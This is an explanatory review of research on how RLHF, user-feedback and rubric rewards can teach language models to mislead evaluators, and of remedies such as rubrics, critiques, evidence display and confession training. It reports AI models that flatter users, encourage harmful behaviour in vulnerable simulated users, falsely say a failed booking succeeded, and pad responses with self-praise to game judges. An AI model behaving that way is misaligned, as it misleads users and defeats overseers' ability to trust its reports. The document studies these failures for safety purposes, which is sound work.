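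If the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, the arguments may be getting more persuasive without being right more often, which is the pattern Wen and colleagues warned about. Only another human study could show whether people would accept more of the wrong answers, and Chandna and colleagues didn't run one. They also re-ran only one of the three setups. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, which was a lot for an academic budget.

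Chandna and colleagues found milder problems in the programming task. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

### The original authors' reply

The version of the re-examination on the forum LessWrong includes a reply from researchers on the original study. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate annotators who don't have time to check a long source. They also say that popular training software commonly truncates text. They argue that leading laboratories may be able to afford training on long texts, but many other companies may not.

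They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended. They didn't instruct the models to deceive anyone, train them on examples of deception or explicitly reward it. In their view, the flaws they built into the reward also differ enough from real annotators' weaknesses that misleading people was a new result of training. They now call their models "model organisms", meaning models that researchers deliberately give a problem in order to study it.

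The argument about annotators is somewhat persuasive, since someone with five minutes and a 28-page lease may well judge a summary without opening the lease. But the annotators in the original study had the passage and could look for a quotation in it, while the reward model couldn't. The reply cites earlier research in which judges also lacked the full passage, but as Chandna and colleagues point out, those judges had other help, such as opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations.

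The argument about truncation is weaker. Annotators' lack of time does not justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer the question. Many developers may shorten texts, but a developer who knew that this made seven in eight questions unanswerable would normally fix it before training.

Chandna and colleagues also complain that the original paper doesn't mention these choices. That isn't quite true of the reward model, because an appendix lists its inputs without the passage. But the appendix also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, even though the code gave the policy part of it, so a reader could easily have taken the list as shorthand. The main text describes the training as a standard RLHF pipeline and gives no indication that the reward model wasn't given the passage.

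### What people's errors still show

The re-examination doesn't affect the measurements of people's errors, because people misjudged the responses regardless of what was wrong with the training. Annotators with the full passage in front of them accepted 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers, compared with 41% to 47% of the untrained models' wrong answers on the same questions. Arguments tuned to score well with a reward model that had no access to the source also misled people who had the source but only three minutes.

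The question-answering results show that such errors can occur when the policy can't do the task and the reward model can't detect the failure, not that ordinary RLHF causes them. The theoretical argument most clearly predicts that a model will learn to give answers that look right under these conditions. A developer could create similar conditions by accident, for example by training on documents too long for the model to read, but the experiment doesn't measure how common that is.

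The programming result is better evidence of a general problem, because the policy saw most problem descriptions in full and the reward was a fair imitation of how annotators tested programs. However, the reward was still an imitation, and nobody has repeated the training with complete descriptions and a higher limit on program length.

Some later work treats the study as more conclusive than this. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how small changes in reward can change a model's behaviour, calls it a "powerful, real-world demonstration". It cites the general-reward setup, in which approval rose by 9.4 points and correctness fell by 1.8, but Chandna and colleagues later got the opposite result for correctness in that setup. They still call the underlying risk plausible for future models.

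### Enough information, and enough skill

If an evaluator, whether a person or a reward model, can't tell right answers from wrong ones, training can reward only qualities such as fluency. Showing the evaluator the source can help, but the model being trained also needs the source to find the right answer. Chandna and colleagues restored the source to both at once, so their gain in accuracy doesn't measure how much a better-informed evaluator contributes alone.

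Results from automatic judges suggest that missing evidence matters in newer systems too. The judges that Sun and colleagues tested saw only the last five screenshots of each session. When a session ran past 16 steps, the judges' false positive rate rose from 20% to 37% and their accuracy fell from 76% to 57%. The final screenshots often didn't show enough to confirm that the agent had completed a long task. Longer tasks may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

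An evaluator can also have all the relevant text but be too weak to use it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. A smaller Gemini model read the whole problem and the written solution, then judged whether the final answer was correct. The researchers had the answer key but didn't use it in this training, so they could see how the judge's verdicts became less accurate.

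The policy's accuracy started slightly below the roughly 66% that the judge could reach by solving problems itself, and training raised it to a peak of about 73%. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to whether answers were right. A policy trained on the answer key instead reached 77%. With an even weaker judge, accuracy began to fall sooner.

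This experiment avoids the main flaw in Wen and colleagues' question-answering setup, because both models could see the problem and the policy could learn to solve it. Misleading solutions still became more common after a while. However, the judge was a fixed AI model, and people might have noticed faults it missed or changed their standards as the solutions changed. Training also helped at first, so a developer who stopped at the peak would have had a better model, but Kenton and colleagues note that the developer wouldn't know when that was on tasks without an answer key.

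Other recent experiments have mixed results. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that the share of responses receiving the highest satisfaction rating rose sharply after RLHF, to more than 80%. On one of its benchmarks, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), training on a flawed reward barely changed how often an already strongly sycophantic model wrongly agreed with a user (47.4% before, 47.9% after). None of these experiments repeated the crucial measurement of how often people accept wrong responses before and after training.

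### When the feedback comes from users

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too eager to please. The company had finished releasing the update three days earlier. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

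The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

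OpenAI released the model after it did well on the company's usual evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

This is the clearest case of a released product in which people's approval was a misleading signal. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with and without the new reward. The update combined several changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

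This evidence is also about users rather than paid annotators. Annotators judge responses to a stranger's request, under written guidelines that can tell them to mark down flattery. Users know what they wanted, which should help them notice a response that misses the point. But they may be upset or hoping to be told they are right, and they usually rate a response before they know whether its advice worked. Their ratings cost the developer nothing, which makes it tempting to train on many of them. Chandna and colleagues stress this difference and accept that training on user feedback has misled people in practice. They think Wen and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about how far training on annotators' judgments does the same.

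The distinction is useful but not absolute, because the general reward in Wen and colleagues' study came from Arena votes, which are a kind of user feedback.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested training on user ratings, with language models playing the users. Carroll also co-wrote the re-examination. In conversations modelled on therapy, some simulated users approved of responses that encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the trained model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers chose how the users would react, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained 11 models on simulated users of this kind and found that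 whether safety training helped depended on the design of the environment.

In another of Williams and colleagues' tests, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. An annotator who saw only the conversation would have no more reason than the user to doubt the booking.

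## What checklists, critiques and automatic checks recover

An annotator who could read the booking tool's log would see the error at once. But a log covers only procedure, and annotators often also lack a list of what to check, a source to check it against, and time. Researchers have tried to supply each. The lease summary is a convenient test of these aids because it omits a deadline, contains a false claim and leaves a question unanswered, and the model may never have read the annex.

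### Listing the requirements first

Rubrics help most with omissions, because the grader starts from a list of requirements. Someone who has read the annex can write the requirement "says that the tenant must book an inspection at least 14 days before leaving", and the grader only has to look for that in the summary.

The list also saves time when there are many responses to grade, as in reinforcement learning. If finding the deadlines takes half an hour, checking 16 summaries from scratch takes eight hours. With a list, it takes half an hour plus perhaps a minute for each summary.

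*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested rubric training using three copies of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers trained the first copy to write rubrics for new prompts, using thousands of rubrics written by experts hired through the data vendor Surge. They trained the second, the verifier, to judge whether a response met each criterion. The third, the policy, received a reward of 1 if the verifier passed every criterion and 0 otherwise.

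The researchers then tested the policy on 1,645 conversations with rubrics written by experts. The share of responses that met every criterion, averaged over three categories of instruction, rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. On MultiChallenge, another group's test of long conversations, the score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%. The score hardly changed on IFEval (89.9% to 90.0%), an older test with requirements that a program can check. Leading models already do very well on it.

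The size of the main gain is uncertain because OpenAI's o3-mini graded the responses, and its F1 score against experts' labels was only 0.723. The same grader judged the model before and after training, but the model may have learned to exploit weaknesses that o3-mini shares with the verifier.

The person who wrote each test-set prompt also wrote its rubric, which is a good way to make the rubric reflect what the writer wanted. A tenant who wrote her own rubric, for example, would probably include the question about March. However, the researchers avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions or an emphasis on factual accuracy, so the results mostly concern clearly stated requirements.

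A model wrote the training rubrics and may have left out some requirements. Its rubrics had an F1 score of 0.79 when compared with experts' rubrics for the same prompts. If that means the model found 79% of the experts' criteria, and its misses were independent, it would produce a complete seven-item rubric only 19% of the time. Misses probably cluster, which would make complete rubrics more common. But when a rubric omits a requirement, the policy gets no reward for meeting it, so training can't teach the policy to look for it.

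A general criterion may not help much either. For example, the criterion "lists every deadline" follows directly from the tenant's instruction, but a grader still has to search the lease and the annex to apply it.

### Partial credit

Developers also have to decide how to combine the criteria into a score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when criteria are added up, a response can make up for missing a critical one by meeting several easy ones. If the lease rubric has seven equally weighted criteria, a summary that fails only the one on deadlines scores 0.86. The policy can then gain only 0.14 by finding the last deadline, which may be the hardest part of the task, whereas it would gain 1 with an all-or-nothing reward.

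He and colleagues compared three rewards. The table shows the percentage of test responses that met every criterion.

| Reward used in training | Complex single requests | Requirements from earlier turns | Developer's standing instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

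The mixed reward has a reported average of 55.7, which would put it between the other two. But its three category scores average 52.8, so either the reported average or one of the scores must be wrong. The all-or-nothing reward did best overall, although partial credit scored eight points higher on requirements from earlier in a conversation. The test used all-or-nothing scoring, which may have favoured the policy trained with that reward.

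An all-or-nothing reward is more sensitive to a grader's mistakes. If a verifier judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time, a response that meets all seven has a 30% chance of getting no reward. A compromise is to group the criteria that matter most and give credit for the group only if the response meets all of them. In the lease rubric, the five deadlines could form one group, and plain language could be scored separately.

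### How well models judge a single requirement

Rubric training depends on a model's verdict on each criterion. People agree closely on such verdicts when the requirements are clear, but models are less reliable. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges of whether a small open-weight model's responses met 653 constraints from 141 instructions. Human annotators labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no", and they agreed with a kappa of 0.88 on a shared tenth of the instructions.

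The judges matched the human labels on 77% to 86% of constraints. People had labelled 85% of the constraints "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would have matched 85% of them. Only three of the seven judges beat that figure in any setting, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because the failures are rare. Lee and colleagues also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, which gives the rare labels as much weight as "yes". A judge that always output "yes" would score about 0.31. The judges tested scored between 0.44 and 0.64, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring highest, so they detected some failures.

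Lee and colleagues broke down results by label for representative judges, and all of these judges did worst on constraints that people had labelled "partial". They called these constraints "yes" more often than "partial". This error systematically favours incomplete work, although its exact size is uncertain because only 33 constraints had that label. For example, a lease summary that lists four of the five deadlines partly meets the criterion "lists every deadline", and a model judge might well pass it. A separate criterion for each deadline would avoid the problem because each would have a clear yes-or-no answer.

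The judges also made random errors. Lee and colleagues asked each judge the same question five times, with some randomness in how it generated its answers, and the label changed at least once on 3% to 35% of constraints, depending on the judge.

A policy can exploit a weak judge. Early in training, He and colleagues' policy began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed", and the verifier gave some of these responses undeserved credit. The researchers trained the verifier on experts' judgments, which raised its F1 score from 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one against self-praise and similar clutter, the other against responses that break off mid-sentence. They say this solved the problem, but they give examples rather than a measured rate.

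*MetaRubric* (2026) tested judges by deleting the part of a response that had earned credit for a criterion. The judges sometimes still gave the credit. This mistake can reverse what a model learns under GRPO, a common training method that reinforces responses scoring above the average for their prompt. Suppose four lease summaries should score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The first is below average, so training should make it less likely. If the judge wrongly gives it another 0.2 for a deadline it doesn't mention, its score of 0.7 is above the new average, and training makes it more likely.

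### Faults outside the rubric

Even a perfect judge can reward a worse response if the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared a model before and after rubric training, using strong AI judges with and without the rubric. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's response on 78.4%.

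The trained model wrote longer responses with more claims. It met 42.5% of the criteria that required including something, up from 27.6%, but did worse on criteria that required avoiding a fault. A stock disclaimer, such as advice to consult a doctor, could also easily satisfy some safety criteria. The judges without a rubric were AI models too, so their preference doesn't prove that the new responses were worse, but the reversal is large enough to take seriously.

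Rubrics help more with omissions than with false claims, because a rubric writer can list the five deadlines but can't predict every false statement a model might make about subletting, pets or repairs. A general criterion such as "every statement about the lease is correct" covers them all, but the grader still has to do the full eight-minute check to apply it.

Developers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes "rubric dropout", which removes random criteria at each training step so that the policy never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. Its own method looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training. Dropout makes existing criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add a missing one. If the original rubric left out the question about March, only a method that revises the rubric could make the policy answer it.

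### Critiques that point to a fault

A critique can help an annotator who has no checklist. If another model writes that the summary omits an inspection that the annex requires, the annotator can check that claim within five minutes, because it means opening one page instead of searching 32.

CriticGPT (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of a critic model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that it outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone. The paper also mentions a trade-off in which critics that report more real faults also report more imaginary ones.

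The trade-off matters because an annotator has to check every reported fault. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a third of lease summaries are incomplete, and a critic flags 60% of those and 20% of the complete ones. Two in five flags would be false, and a summary with no flag would still have a 20% chance of being incomplete, down from 33%. Model reviewers have been much worse at detecting omissions than added mistakes, so an annotator shouldn't treat the lack of a flag as evidence that nothing is missing.

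### Showing evidence without the verdict

An annotator may also accept a critique without checking it. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's work helped people. The fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Workers recruited through Prolific judged whether sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate, and the researchers compared these judgments with labels from high-quality annotators.

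The AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for their majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, while the majority vote was right on 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave separate groups of workers different parts of the AI's output. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, showing workers the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict was the only form of help that significantly improved average accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, these workers were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be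 due to chance.

Workers who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were correct 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted workers when it was wrong. The verdict therefore made workers less accurate in the cases where a human check was needed. Showing workers two AI arguments, one for each side, neither helped nor hurt.

When workers with evidence judged the difficult sentences, the combined system's accuracy reached 91.3%, two percentage points higher than with unassisted workers. Practice may explain part of this gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the accuracy of unassisted individuals had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the combined system reached 90.3% without any assistance to workers. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence,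 reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 27%.

In the lease example, this kind of help would place the subletting clause beside the summary's sentence about subletting and let the annotator decide whether the two match. It would help much less with the missing deadline, because the summary has no sentence about it to check. A tool for finding omissions would have to start from the instruction rather than the summary, for example by showing the annotator every passage in the lease that mentions a date or period.

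Checking facts takes time even with help. Across the ten groups, workers judged about 14 sentences an hour, so a ten-sentence summary would take about 42 minutes.

Combining people and AI helped less in a broader follow-up. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 participants on questions about facts, long texts, specialist knowledge and deception. Combining their answers raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of questions, and the AI's stated confidence poorly predicted which ones.

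On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI alone (37.7%). Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

In the same study, researchers also divided questions into parts and asked people to answer the parts the AI was unsure about. This improved accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required a search, but made no difference on three tests of detecting deception. The researchers suggest that dividing up a conversation produces questions about its subject, not about whether the AI is being deceptive. Such questions could help someone work out whether the tenant can leave in March, but not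 whether the model had opened the annex.

### Checks by program

A program can check two of the tenant's seven requirements exactly, the word limit and the quotation. It could also search the summary for "14 days", but a correct summary that said "two weeks" would fail.

Tests of code have the same weakness. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks in which a model changes an existing project and its code must pass tests the model can't see. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken.

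An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, running tests and inspecting the project's files, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 as broken. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken. The engineers formed their own judgment before seeing the AI's analysis, which should have reduced the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

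Some tests, like a checker that accepts only "14 days", rejected correct code because it didn't match details missing from the instructions. Other tests covered too little and passed incomplete work. The engineers reported inadequate coverage in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents reported it in 4.1%. Some instructions omitted requirements that the tests enforced, and others misled the model.

These flaws make a high pass rate hard to interpret. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. It could have done so by writing incomplete code that passed weak tests, guessing unstated details, or reproducing a memorized original solution.

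In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the older test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its material in training. OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of Pro too.

A better test suite can reduce these errors, but it can check only what someone thought to specify. For example, a word count or text search would not show that the tenant still doesn't know whether to give notice.

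### Experts with more time

A careful person with 48 minutes could verify almost everything about the lease summary except whether the model read the annex. But expert review is less reliable when checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it.

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses to test AI models. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. A typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags seemed valid.

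Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath in June after a human review. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12. The first round of expert vetting had therefore missed many errors, although the experts knew the subject far better than an ordinary annotator would.

A program marks the test answers, so an error in the answer key can make it reject a correct solution every time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the new version of the test shows a significant increase in AI mathematical capabilities. The models hadn't changed, so faults in the test probably caused at least some of their earlier failures.

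This is also a good result for AI critiques. The review flagged specific problems, and experts had time to confirm or reject each one. The specialists in the DeepFact study likewise became much more accurate when AI agents gave them evidence against existing verdicts. An annotator with five minutes might accept or ignore the same critiques without checking them.

A developer could still have experts carefully check a small set of examples. Checking 50 lease summaries at 48 minutes each would take 40 hours. The developer could then mix those summaries into ordinary work and measure how many of the faulty ones annotators accept. Some of the experts' verdicts would be wrong too, and the corrections to FrontierMath suggest that the developer should have the verdicts rechecked.

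### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

The remaining approach is to ask the model what it did. In December 2025, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* described training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output after its answer. This "confession" lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. It can therefore cover procedures that the answer doesn't show.

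A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. If the model cheats on the task and then admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets another for the admission, so it has no reason to hide the failure to protect the first reward.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of runs. This is a share of all runs, including those with no violation, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be 22% if the model broke them in 20% of runs, and about 7% if it broke them in 60%.

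In one example, a user asked for a letter with sentences that alternated between exactly 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. A weak AI judge that couldn't count well accepted them. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement. OpenAI trained the model's answers and confessions against this judge. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the model eventually confessed to nearly all of these failures.

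*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that admitting a failure is often easier than defending a lie. If a false claim of success would fool the judge half the time, the model earns more reward by admitting the failure as long as the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time. The judge probably will if the model can show the failure by pointing to a sentence and counting the words.

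This argument is weaker when the judge cannot catch a false claim of success. A claim like "The summary lists every deadline" is as hard to check in a confession as in the original answer. If the judge accepted this claim 95% of the time when it was false, but accepted a true admission of failure only 90% of the time, the model would earn more reward by lying. OpenAI's word-count experiment is encouraging because its judge was also weak, but OpenAI calls its results a proof of concept at limited scale.

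Confessions also miss mistakes the model hasn't detected. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as an unclear instruction or an unrecognised mistake. A model that had skipped the annex could report that, but one that had read it and overlooked the inspection deadline might wrongly report that its list was complete. Barak and colleagues add that confessions may not reveal problems nobody thought to ask about.

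Confessions also don't correct the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits leaving out a deadline keeps its reward for the incomplete summary. Developers could penalise the admitted omission, but that would give the model a reason to stop admitting omissions. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to find misbehaviour, not prevent it.

Asking a model for a report may not be enough. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) prompted models to fill in a separate record of their work while writing their answer, but did not train them to make it honest. The record largely repeated the account in the answer. However, the paper cites a study by Guo and colleagues in which a specific instruction to report problems reduced deceptive reports when tools failed.

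Models are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models in general terms and asked how they would behave. The average correlation between their predictions and their actual behaviour was only 0.04, and they tended to understate how much harmful behaviour they would show. Confessing is easier in one respect, because the model can look back at what it has just done.

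Some models report faults they may not have. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked three ordinary models about habits that researchers had trained into other models. On four of the habits, including inventing citations and self-promotion, Llama 3.3 70B confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in no more than 2.5%. Llama may sometimes invent citations, so some of its confessions could be true. If a model reported that its lease summary had left out a deadline, the annotator would still have to open the annex to check.
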